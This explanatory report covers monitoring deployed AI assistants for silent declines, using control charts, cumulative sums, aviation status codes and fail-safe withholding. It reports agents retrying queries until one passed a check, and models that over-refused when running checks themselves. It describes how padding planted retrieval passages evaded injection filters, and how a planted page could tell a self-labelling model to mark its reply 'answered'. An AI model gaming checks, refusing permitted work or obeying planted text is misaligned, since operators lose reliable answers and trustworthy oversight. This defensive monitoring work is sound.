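Several sources recommend or describe repeated testing of deployed systems. *AI Assurance* (2026) argues that companies should test continuously, not only before a release. In its example, after an unannounced model update, a travel assistant stops recommending nonstop flights first. No error appears, and the company finds the problem weeks later, after satisfaction scores drop.

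*PRISM* (2026) describes a tool that reruns its whole test suite every day against a deployed assistant's instructions. If a previously passing test fails, the tool drafts new instructions for the operator to review. A failure that the tests cover should therefore stay hidden for a day at most. But the tool uses OpenAI's API to generate the tests, simulate the conversations and judge the replies, so one faulty model could affect both the assistant and its judge.

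The best long-term data come from a much simpler check. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where companies offer access to a model). They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's average with the previous day's and flagged only unusually large differences.

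They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI in 6.9 combined years. No provider confirmed a change. Two replied that they could not share details, and two others did not answer.

As a rough guide, an operator using 0.86 a year as λ would need to check about every eight and a half days for an unnoticed change to be present no more than 1% of the time. But a change is not necessarily a failure, and some of these changes may have improved the model. The 0.86 figure also leaves out faults in the operator's own documents and search software, which could be more common.

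Cost helps explain why thorough tests are less common. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would cost $0.14 a year with their method, and that repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions would cost $332. An earlier project, DailyBench, gave five models a broad set of tests four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The one-letter check cannot show whether the assistant still answers "45 Nm", but an operator could use it to decide when to ask the more expensive questions.

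After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. There were still complaints about Claude Code the following spring, although product changes caused them. There is still little evidence on how many useless answers such tests catch in retrieval-augmented systems.

### Breaking the system on purpose

The program that runs the test questions can also fail, as the 67 empty checks in Wu's system did. Wu now requires "sabotage validation" for every new guard. The developer introduces the fault that the guard is supposed to catch, confirms that the guard fires, and reverses the change.

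This practice exposed other useless guards. Some searched the code for a particular piece of text and found it in their own instructions. Separately, the summary of the checks counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it reported that every rule held. In another incident, a program that monitored the rest of the system stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it.

Using a language model as the monitor does not remove the need for such tests. Wu added a language-model monitor that reviewed the previous day's output, and it found real problems. It also had faults, including one that made it falsely report that a message had been cut short.

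For the workshop, the operator could try these deliberate faults and changes:

| What the operator does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Removes the torque table from the index | The test question about the bolt fails |
| Gives the checking program the courteous paragraph | The program rejects it |
| Gives it "Tighten the bolt to 60 Nm" | The program rejects it |
| Gives it "Forty-five newton metres" | The program accepts it |
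| Stops the program that asks the questions | An alarm reports that results are missing |

The list of correct answers needs checking too. Green and Bell say that plants must regularly calibrate their test instruments. If an instrument turns out to be faulty, the plant must recheck all the equipment tested with it since its last good calibration. Suppose the manufacturer raised the torque from 40 to 45 Nm in March and the operator updated neither the index nor the list of answers. The assistant would keep passing the test by answering "40 Nm". If the operator discovered this in June, they would have to correct the list and repeat the tests for every value that had changed since March.

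Deliberate faults carry the same risk as the lever at Buncefield, because someone may forget to undo them. Working on a copy of the index protects the mechanics, but it doesn't test whether an alarm from the live assistant reaches anyone. To check that, the operator has to remove the torque table from the live index briefly, put it back after the alarm arrives, and ask for the bolt's torque again.

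## Can a decline be seen across many answers?

Test questions reveal faults only in the topics they cover, but mechanics ask about whatever they need to know. One vague reply may mean little, but a rise in vague replies over several weeks suggests that something has changed. Process plants look for similar declines in their control loops, each of which has a sensor, a controller and something the controller adjusts, such as a valve. If the valve begins to stick, the loop keeps running, but the temperature or pressure strays further from its target.

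*Control System Performance Monitoring* (Dumont, Kammer and colleagues, 2002) cites studies that put the half-life of a control loop's performance at about six months. The average process engineer is responsible for 400 loops, and checking one by hand takes about two hours. Checking all 400 would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, so engineers need statistics that they can calculate automatically from routine operating data.

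### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart shows a measurement over time, with a line at its normal average and a limit on each side, usually three standard deviations away. A point outside the limits is an alarm.

Suppose the workshop assistant answers 100 questions a day, and a judge scores each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5. The daily mean is normally 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the lower limit is 4.2. If a fault lowers the mean to 4.4, most daily means will still be above the limit. According to figures from JMP, a maker of statistics software, the chart would take 44 days on average to raise an alarm.

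The control chart judges each day separately, so ten slightly low days in a row count for nothing. The cumulative sum chart adds them up. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page and notes its use for detecting changes in machine-learning systems. For a falling score, the sum on day *t* is:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\frac{m-x_t}{s}-k\right)$$

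Here *x* is the day's mean score, *m* is the normal mean and *s* is its standard deviation. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Because the sum can't go below zero, a run of good days can't build up credit that would hide a later decline. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. With *k* = 0.5, five days might look like this:

| Day | Mean score | Added to the sum | Sum |
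|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.47 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.38 | 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4.41 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.52 | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.4 |

If the mean has fallen to 4.4, the sum grows by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day on average and reaches *h* = 5 after about 10 days. A table from the software company SAS gives an average of 10.4 days.

A smaller decline takes much longer to find. Suppose one section of the manual drops out of the index, and answers to the 1% of questions that depend on it score 2.5 points lower. The overall mean falls by 0.025, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The sum then changes by an average of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 per day, so it keeps returning to zero and exceeds 5 only after an unusual run of low days. The average delay in the SAS table is 142 days.

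A different choice of *k* and *h* helps. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best *k* is half the shift to be detected, in standard deviations. For this decline that is 0.125, and the closest value in the SAS table is 0.25. The table below gives the average number of days before an alarm, using the JMP figures for the control chart and the SAS figures for the cumulative sums.

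| Fall in the daily mean | Control chart | Cumulative sum, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | Cumulative sum, *k* = 0.25, *h* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 931 | 737 |
| 0.025 | 281 | 142 | 84 |
| 0.05 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 10.4 | 11.4 |

The control chart also reacts to rises, which account for half of its false alarms. The option in the last column is a good choice for the workshop because it detects the small decline almost two months sooner, although it takes one day longer to detect the large one and gives false alarms somewhat more often.

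All these figures depend on the assumption that the daily means are independent, follow a bell curve and have a known average and spread. If a workshop gets its hardest questions every Monday, its daily means are not independent, and the operator would need to allow for the weekly pattern.

### A separate chart for each topic

The overall mean dilutes a failure in one topic. Suppose the manual has 100 topics and mechanics ask one question about each every day. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, as in the example. The failed topic's score drops by 2.5 standard deviations on its own chart. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the SAS table gives an average delay of 3.1 days for that chart, compared with 142 days for the chart of the overall mean.

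Running more charts also produces more false alarms. One chart produces a false alarm about every 931 days, so 100 charts produce one about every 9 days. The operator can compensate by raising *h*. In the SAS table, raising it from 5 to 6 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds half a day to the detection of a fall this large. If that pattern continues, *h* = 9.6 would make false alarms 100 times rarer, and detection would take about five and a half days.

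Single scores also tend to be more skewed than averages, with most near the top of the scale and an occasional very low one. If one ordinary answer in 20 scored 1, some topic would get two such scores in a row about every four days, and two in a row are enough to exceed *h* = 5. If mechanics ask about a topic once a month instead of once a day, collecting three scores takes three months instead of three days.

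The operator still needs the overall chart. If every score fell by 0.1, each topic's chart would show a drop of only a tenth of a standard deviation, which could go unnoticed for months.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested both approaches on real answers, with an artificial drop in quality added to one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild drop, while separate monitors detected it at the same cost. Li used 30 separate monitors, one for each combination of six topics and five qualities such as correctness. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, Li allowed each monitor only a thirtieth of that chance, a standard adjustment called a Bonferroni correction.

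Without such precautions, a monitor can raise far too many false alarms. Li also tried what the paper calls the industry default, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent data after every new observation. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate when used once, but repeating it raised false alarms in 75% of the runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

### Has the assistant changed, or the judge?

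Scores can also change because the judge has become stricter or more lenient. When Li replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, average scores for some qualities rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is almost 0.3 points on the workshop's five-point scale, enough to hide a real decline of 0.1 points. Stricter instructions to the original judge lowered some scores by the equivalent of 0.6 to 0.9 points.

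Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and have the judge rescore them at regular intervals. The answers never change, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed. With 200 fixed answers and one rescored for every five new answers, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. Detection took about 500 answers, or five days at the workshop's rate. With 50 fixed answers and one rescored for every 20 new answers, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

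A small workshop can afford to score every answer with the stronger judge, which costs about 16 cents per 100 answers at the prices Li reports. A service with a million answers a day would pay about $1,560 a day, so it has more reason to look for signals that don't require scoring every answer. Such signals can also reveal problems that the judge misses.

### What users do next

A mechanic who gets a courteous paragraph may ask again, look elsewhere or give up. Each reaction leaves a trace that the operator could count, but each also has innocent explanations:

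| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same question again | The first reply was useless | The mechanic forgot the value |
| A similar question in other words | The mechanic is trying to get a better reply | The mechanic has moved on to the next bolt |
| No further messages | The mechanic gave up | The mechanic got the answer |
| A torque in the work order that the reply lacked | The mechanic had to find it elsewhere | The mechanic already knew it |

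Because these explanations are always present, the operator has to look for a change from the usual rate, and small changes are hard to detect. Potts and Sudhof's study of ChatGPT conversations found some overt sign of trouble in about 21% of failures. Suppose one failure in five leads the mechanic to rephrase the question, and mechanics normally rephrase 10% of questions anyway. A fault affecting 1% of questions would then raise the rate by only 0.2 percentage points. With 100 questions a day, the daily rate has a standard deviation of 3 points, so the change would be almost impossible to see in the overall rate.

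Corrections by users may be more informative. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied software that drafts clinical notes in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. They monitored the drafts and the clinicians' edits for 60 days before and after a known model update. Their method repeatedly guesses how the text has changed, then tests each guess by comparing the next note with 30 notes from before the update. It raises an alarm when enough guesses have proved right.

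This worked faster than monitors with a measure fixed in advance. A narrow fixed measure, such as whether a reply in the workshop contains a torque, may miss an unexpected change. A broad one, such as the average similarity of replies to last month's, is slow to detect anything.

The update was an improvement. Clinicians made fewer edits to reorganize notes or remove unneeded text, and many said the notes were better. A monitor like this detects change in either direction, so someone still has to check whether the change is a decline. The study also used an update whose date was already known, so it is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on an unannounced fault.

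There is less evidence about users who abandon a tool. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a recommendation system that began showing repetitive content. People looked at less in each session and more often stopped scrolling, but the share who clicked stayed flat. Confirming the cause took one to two weeks and a special audit. The paper gives no figures for this case. Browsing recommendations also differs from looking up a fact, since a short visit may be the best outcome for a mechanic who needs one number.

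### What the replies have in common

The simplest signal in the replies themselves is the share that contain a specific value. If 100 questions a day ask for a torque and 95% of the replies normally give one, the daily share has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. A fall to 90% would then trigger the cumulative-sum alarm in three or four days. A polite reply with no torque value lowers the share, but a wrong value such as "60 Nm" does not, so this count can't replace a check for accuracy. There seems to be no published test of how well it detects soft failures.

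An operator can also group replies by meaning and compare the size of each group with a stored baseline. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes comparisons with either the previous period or the original one. A slow decline is easier to see against the original period. If the share of replies that give a torque value falls by one point a week, each week looks much like the last, but after 20 weeks the share is 20 points below the baseline.

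An operator can also ask the same question many times and measure how consistent the replies are. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses repeated questions to audit which brands language models recommend, and lists several measures of how much the replies vary. Pandey proposes sending the same request in different forms and counting how often the results agree. In another of Pandey's cases, a service that decided who could access company resources gave different decisions depending on whether the request came through the web interface or the API. Engineers found this only by sending matched pairs of requests.

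For the mechanic's question, a drop in agreement between answers would be a useful warning. But high agreement proves little, because ten identical polite paragraphs with no torque value agree as well as ten replies of "45 Nm".

Across different questions, the concern is the opposite: replies that become too similar. If the assistant starts sending every mechanic to the manufacturer's documentation, replies about 100 different bolts will look alike. A common measure is the normalized entropy, which is 1 when outputs are spread evenly over *K* categories and 0 when all fall into one:

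$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i$$

where *p* is the share of outputs in each category. Pandey gives an example with five weeks of 100 outputs each, in which accuracy hardly changes while diversity, the number of categories in use divided by the number of outputs, collapses. The last column recalculates the entropy with *K* fixed at the original 20 categories.

| Week | Categories in use | Accuracy | Diversity | Published entropy | Entropy with *K* = 20 |
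|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.965 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.200 | 0.979 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

The published entropy is higher in week 4 than in week 1, although 12 of the 20 categories have disappeared. The numbers are consistent with *K* being the number of categories still in use, so the measure shows only how evenly those categories are used. An operator who used the same measure could miss most of the collapse.

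Bajaj cites this example as empirical data, but Pandey simulated it and deliberately held accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88. The example illustrates that accuracy and diversity can change separately, but it isn't evidence of how often they do. The two papers also aren't fully independent, since Pandey was the second reviewer of the incidents in Bajaj's paper.

The diversity of answers can also fall for a good reason. After a recall, half the workshop may ask about the same bolt and correctly get the same answer. The operator should therefore compare the diversity of the answers with the diversity of the questions.

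### The best achievable performance

All these methods compare the assistant with its own past. If it has given polite but unhelpful answers about gearbox bolts since it was installed, those answers are part of the normal mean and no chart will raise an alarm. Control engineers can identify loops that have always performed badly with the Harris index, which compares a loop's variance with the lowest variance any controller could achieve.

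The lower bound comes from the delay in the process. Suppose a heater takes three minutes to affect the temperature. No controller can correct a disturbance sooner than that, so the variation it causes in the meantime is unavoidable. Let σ² be the variance of the new disturbances that arrive each minute, and ψ the fraction of a disturbance still present after a given number of minutes. With a delay of *b* minutes:

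$$\sigma^2_{\min}=(1+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{b-1}^2)\,\sigma^2\qquad\text{index}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{actual}}}{\sigma^2_{\min}}$$

If 80% of a disturbance remains after one minute and 60% after two, the minimum variance is (1 + 0.64 + 0.36)σ² = 2σ². A loop with an actual variance of 4σ² has an index of 2, so a perfect controller could halve its variance.

Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, explain that engineers who know the delay can estimate the minimum from routine data, without disturbing the plant. They also note that a loop can have the best possible index and still vary too much for the product. In that case a better controller won't help, and engineers have to change the process, for example by shortening the delay.

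Dumont and colleagues call the index's comparison with a perfect controller "overly pessimistic" in general, because it ignores restrictions such as how far a valve can open. The comparison is also invalid for a loop that oscillates. Poor records can distort the index. In one of their examples, the plant's archive had compressed the data to save space, which raised the apparent variance from 32 to 54 although the loop had not changed. A workshop that stored only the first few lines of each reply could similarly lose the torque value and count a good answer as a bad one.

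An equivalent for the assistant would need to know the best answer that the available documents allow. One way to find out is to give a sample of questions to a careful person with access to the whole collection. In this invented example, the assistant's results seem to get worse in April:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled | 200 | 200 |
| Answered by the person | 160 | 140 |
| Answered usefully by the assistant | 136 | 119 |
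| Assistant's share of all questions | 68% | 59.5% |
| Assistant's share of the best achievable | 85% | 85% |

The assistant did as well as before relative to what was possible. Either the collection now lacks some of the answers, or mechanics are asking about things it never covered, and adjusting the model would not fix either problem.

As with judgments of sufficient context, the result depends on whether the person may use only the retrieved passages, the whole index or the manufacturer's current manuals.

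The Harris index is easy to compute because the delay sets a limit that engineers can estimate from ordinary operating data. Nothing comparable is known for language models, so a person or a stronger model has to produce the reference answers. A person would need about 33 hours to answer 200 questions at ten minutes each. A stronger model with a slower, wider search could cost less, but any answer it missed would make the assistant look better than it is.

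Control engineers often settle for a more modest reference. Harris and Seppala describe a version of the index in which the user chooses the benchmark. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) measures how far a controller's current performance is from performance already known to be acceptable. For the workshop, the reference could be a month in which mechanics checked a large sample of replies against the manual and were satisfied. Replies on any topic the sample missed could still have been wrong all along.

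## What should the system do when a monitor raises an alarm?

A control chart may show that the workshop assistant has become less useful, but that doesn't help the mechanic who is reading its courteous paragraph now. An alarm helps that mechanic only if it changes what appears on the screen. Aircraft equipment sends a status with each measurement that indicates whether the receiver should use the value.

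### A status field for each measurement

Computers and instruments on many airliners exchange data in a format called ARINC 429. Each message, or word, has 32 bits. AIM's *ARINC 429 Specification Tutorial* (2019) describes the fields, which include eight bits for the name of the quantity, 19 for its value and two for its status. For ordinary binary measurements, the status codes are:

| Code | Status | Meaning |
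|---|---|---|
| 11 | Normal operation | The sender is working normally |
| 01 | No computed data | The data are unreliable for some reason other than a failure of the sender |
| 00 | Failure warning | The sender has a failure that could make the data unreliable |
| 10 | Functional test | The word contains a test result |

A system that receives a value marked "no computed data" or "failure warning" can ignore that value, so the failure is no longer silent. The two codes also point to different remedies. A radio receiver reports "no computed data" when it is too far from its station, and "failure warning" when it has a broken circuit that needs repair.

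For binary measurements, a sender that leaves both status bits at zero signals a failure, which is a safe default. In words that carry on/off data, the codes for normal operation and failure warning are reversed, so the sender and receiver must agree on what the codes mean.

### Four labels for an answer

The workshop assistant could attach a similar status to each reply. These four labels are a proposal, not an existing standard:

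| Label | When it applies | Closest aircraft status | What the mechanic could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | The passages give one torque for the bolt, and the reply gives the same one | Normal operation | The reply and its source |
| Evidence missing | The passages give no torque for the bolt | No computed data | A notice that the search found no value |
| Sources conflict | The passages give different torques for the bolt | None | Both values, with the date of each manual |
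| Check failed | The reply omits or contradicts the torque in the passages, or the check did not run | Failure warning | The passage in place of the reply |

For simple lookups, the program outside the model that searches for a figure in Nm could assign the labels if it also matched the bolt's part number. If the passages give 45 Nm, "I cannot find this", the courteous paragraph and "60 Nm" would all get "check failed". If the retriever missed the torque table, all four replies would get "evidence missing", even a correct "45 Nm" that the model produced from its training.

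Each reply should carry the label "check failed" until the program finishes, so that a crash leaves the warning in place.

The label "Answered" would not prove that the value is right, since the manual may be outdated. The program also couldn't label a reply to "Why does this engine run rough?", because there is no single figure to search for. A second model would have to label that reply, and its label could be wrong.

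### When the sender writes its own label

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began to send false values. Two minutes later the flight computers pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

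The false values included the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), which jumped from 2.1 to 50.625 degrees and back. The ATSB found that the bits for 50.625 degrees matched those for an altitude of 37,000 feet, so the unit had probably labeled altitude data as angle of attack. The flight computers compared readings from all three units, but their method couldn't handle false readings 1.2 seconds apart.

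The module that probably mixed up the values also assembled the data words, including their status bits. It marked most of the false air data as normal operation. The ATSB defines that status to mean only that the sending system "detected no problems with the output data", and none of the unit's self-tests checked for this problem. The unit did, however, mark its faulty motion data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid.

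A separate module then added a parity bit, which lets the receiver detect some changes to a word in transit. The false angle passed this check because it was a correctly formed word. An external check is therefore not enough if it examines only the format. A program that checked only whether the assistant's reply was complete and polite would also pass the courteous paragraph.

If the assistant's model labeled its own reply, whatever made the reply vague could also make the label wrong. A planted page could contain an instruction to label the reply "answered". A separate program would not follow that instruction, but it would still depend on the same passages.

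### How soon must a warning arrive?

Satellite navigation standards limit how long a dangerous error may last before the user gets a warning. This limit is the time to alert. The service document for EGNOS, a European system that corrects GPS signals and warns of faults, lists the international requirements:

| Phase of flight | Largest tolerable horizontal error | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|
| Over an ocean | 7.4 km | 5 minutes |
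| Near an airport | 1.85 km | 15 seconds |
| Approach without precise vertical guidance | 556 m | 10 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 6 seconds |

The time limit runs from the fault to the warning. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* describes how EGNOS divides this time among the stations that receive the signals, the center that processes them, and the equipment that sends the warning through a satellite.

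In the workshop, the warning must arrive before the mechanic tightens the bolt. Suppose the mechanic tightens it 20 seconds after the reply appears. If the check takes 5 seconds and delivering the warning takes 1, the mechanic has 14 seconds to notice it. A judge that scores replies overnight can help the operator find a fault, but not in time to warn the mechanic.

Many assistants display a reply word by word, so "60 Nm" could be on the screen before the check begins. For safety-critical bolts, the system should hold the whole reply until the check is complete, even though the mechanic waits a few seconds longer.

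### Warning or withholding

When a check fails, the system can show the reply with a warning or withhold it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compares these responses in tests where agents, which are language models that use other software to carry out tasks, sent requests to another service's API. In a silent API failure, the service returns the success code 200 with a plausible result that doesn't answer the request.

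The main test used 36 questions, such as how many tumor samples had passed quality control, about a catalog of 400 invented records. The researchers built six faults into the service, including ignoring a condition, treating "and" as "or", adding one to the count, and reporting no more than five records. Each fault persisted, so asking again gave the same wrong number. Seven open models answered every question twice under each fault, and twice with no fault.

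To detect the faults, the harness, the program that runs the agent's requests, sent extra queries and compared the counts:

$$N(\text{tumor and passed})+N(\text{tumor and not passed})=N(\text{tumor})$$

If 90 of 120 tumor samples passed the quality condition, the correct counts are 90 that passed, 30 that did not, and 120 in total. A service that ignores the condition returns 120 for all three queries. The harness can detect the error without knowing the correct counts, because the first two should add up to the third.

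The results depended mostly on what happened after the check failed:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn the agent and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the value | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The agents detected the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing the agents to give no number greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

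Withholding results also requires good evidence. When a language-model judge could block results but didn't see the extra counts, 70.8% of the answers were still wrong. With the counts, that fell to 6.1%. Hiding the failed number from the agent also mattered. When the harness left the number visible but accepted only checked counts, 8.8% of the answers were wrong, partly because agents tried other queries until one passed the check.

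Three newer models from OpenAI responded differently to warnings:

| Model | No guard | Warning | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% wrong | 11.3% wrong | 0.0% wrong |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% wrong | 53.9% wrong | 0.2% wrong |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% wrong | 63.2% wrong | 1.4% wrong |

A warning was fairly effective for Sol but had no effect on Luna. When the three models had to run the check themselves, only 4.5% of their answers were wrong, but their accuracy when there was no fault dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%. They had probably started refusing most questions, which is another reason to run the check outside the model.

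The study is strong evidence for withholding a false number from an agent, but weaker evidence for withholding one from a mechanic, who might take a warning more seriously than most of these models did. In the workshop, the closest match to those models is the software that copies torque values into work orders, which could easily copy "60 Nm" and ignore the warning beside it.

### What withholding costs

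Withholding the answer when a monitor raises an alarm turns a silent failure into a refusal. When a fault was present, 95.8% of the guarded runs ended without a number, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The assistant becomes nearly fail-silent, and the operator can now see its failures in the refusal count.

Dip and colleagues calculated that withholding answers would lose only a few correct ones if a quarter of the tasks had a fault. Out of 100 tasks, the unguarded agents would give about 68 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. With withholding, they would give about 64 correct answers and 2 wrong ones.

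Withholding a result can also lead to a correct answer if the agent learns what went wrong. In one experiment, agents received documentation for nine real research databases, with the name of one search filter slightly wrong. Without a guard, 89.8% of the answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. When the harness rejected the false name and listed the valid ones, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were correct. After an incident with an Airbus A320, the ATSB similarly advised designers to make sure alerts show pilots which source of information is wrong. For a mechanic, an alert that reads "The manual gives 45 Nm, but the reply does not" is more useful than "check failed".

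Automatically repairing a failed count is riskier than withholding it. Dip and colleagues tried a version that recalculated failed counts by another route, and tested it on 216 tasks with six new kinds of fault. It returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. Withholding failed counts instead gave 41 correct counts and 53 wrong ones. All 53 came from faults that the check couldn't detect, because the false counts still added up.

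The harness withheld a value only if the check's estimated false-alarm rate was 1% or lower, and otherwise gave a warning. The count check qualified because the equation holds for any service that applies its filters correctly. For a rule learned from examples, the estimate was 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of good results on which the rule had held. A rule that searches replies for a torque would therefore need 98 good replies without a false alarm. This test is fairly weak, since a rule with a 3% false-alarm rate would pass it about one time in 20.

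### How many alarms are real?

Most checks for soft failures will be less exact than adding up counts. Suppose a share *s* of replies are soft failures, a monitor detects a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the other replies. Then:

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{sd}{sd+(1-s)f}$$

If 0.5% of replies are soft failures, 10,000 replies contain 50 of them. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate catches 45 of these and also flags about 498 other replies. Only about 8% of the 543 alarms are real, and checking all 543 at three minutes each would take about 27 hours.

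Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection:

| Monitor | Alarms per 10,000 replies | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 543 | 8% |
| 100% detection, 5% false alarms | 548 | 9% |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 145 | 31% |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 55 | 82% |

A second check on the flagged replies would also help. If it had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 40 real alarms and 25 false ones would remain. But the two checks together would miss 19% of soft failures, compared with 10% for the first check alone.

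People stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false. Process plants therefore try to limit the number of alarms, and a common guideline is an average of no more than about one every ten minutes per operator. The ATSB counted at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings in the two minutes before the Qantas aircraft first pitched down. The crew were getting an alert about every three seconds, and most were spurious.

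The A330 ranks its alerts by urgency. A red warning requires immediate action and sounds until the problem ends or the crew cancels it. An amber caution chimes once, and the least serious cautions are silent. The workshop could likewise interrupt the mechanic only for a failed check on a safety-critical bolt, and put a vague reply about floor mats on a list for the operator to review later.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

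A monitor that produces a score needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and a fixed threshold can fail even if the scores still rank good items above bad ones. Suppose a judge gives vague replies 3.3 and useful ones 4.5, and the system flags anything below 3.5. If a more lenient judge scores everything 0.3 higher, the vague replies get 3.6 and pass, even though they still rank below the useful ones.

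Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found this problem in filters that screen retrieved passages for planted text. On medical questions, a filter they had trained caught every planted passage at its chosen threshold. When they padded those passages with shuffled words to match the length of ordinary documents, the filter missed 98.6% of them, because it had learned to flag short documents.

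The filter still ranked passages well, with about a 95% chance that a randomly chosen planted passage would rank above a randomly chosen clean one. But with the threshold reset to allow 5% false alarms, it missed 32.1% of the planted passages, a failure that the ranking score alone would not have shown.

Resetting the threshold did not fix another filter, RAGuard, which relied partly on planted passages beginning with the user's question. Without the question, its miss rate at the original threshold rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. With the threshold reset to 5% false alarms, it still missed 79.6%, so its ranking had also become much worse.

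These tests were small, with 40 questions per document collection, and used planted passages. A different type of model trained on the same features detected all the padded passages, so the collapse wasn't inevitable. But the omission in reporting seems common. Of 21 published evaluations Kumar and Sahaym reviewed, 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold in use.

Where to set the threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule that blocks an item if its probability of being bad is at least

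$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

where ρ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of blocking a good item. If both mistakes cost the mechanic five minutes, ρ is 1 and the system should withhold a reply only when it is at least 50% likely to be bad. An alarm that is real 8% of the time would justify withholding only if a miss cost at least 11 times as much as a false alarm. That is unlikely for a courteous paragraph, but reasonable if the danger is a wrong torque on a brake bolt. The rule also requires accurate probabilities, which the filter no longer gave once the passages were padded.

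### When to show the documents instead

A system can also respond to a failure by continuing in a simpler, degraded mode. After the Qantas aircraft pitched down a second time, its flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks the usual automatic protection against a high angle of attack. The faulty unit kept sending false angle readings until landing, but the aircraft didn't pitch down again. The crew did have less protection against a real stall, though.

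For the assistant, the simplest degraded mode is an ordinary document search, which shows pages from the manual without a written answer. Whether this is better than a refusal depends on why the check failed:

| Situation | Better response |
|---|---|
| The passages give 45 Nm, but the reply is vague | Show the page with the torque table |
| Two editions of the manual disagree | Show both pages and their dates |
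| The passages contain no torque for the bolt | Search the whole manual by part number, then refer the mechanic to the printed copy |
| A planted page may have caused the failure | Search only reviewed manuals |
| The index is damaged | Use a separate copy of the manual |
| The question needs an explanation drawn from several pages | Offer the pages, and send the question to an experienced mechanic |

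Showing the page also reduces the time lost to a false alarm. If a mechanic loses five minutes to a refusal but only one to reading the right page, then ρ for a miss that wastes five minutes rises from 1 to 5, and the threshold for withholding the reply falls from 50% to about 17%. Neither study tested this fallback, and a long or badly scanned manual could take much more than a minute to read.

The fallback should share as few parts as possible with the main system. The A330's standby instruments have their own air-pressure probe and motion sensors, so they can still work when the main units fail. If the torque table went missing from the assistant's index, a document search that used the same index would miss it too.

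The screen must also show that the fallback is in use. The owner of Wu's personal assistant got no such notice when a backup routine wrote the weekly review. A mechanic who sees "Search results only: no answer checked" knows to read the page before starting work.
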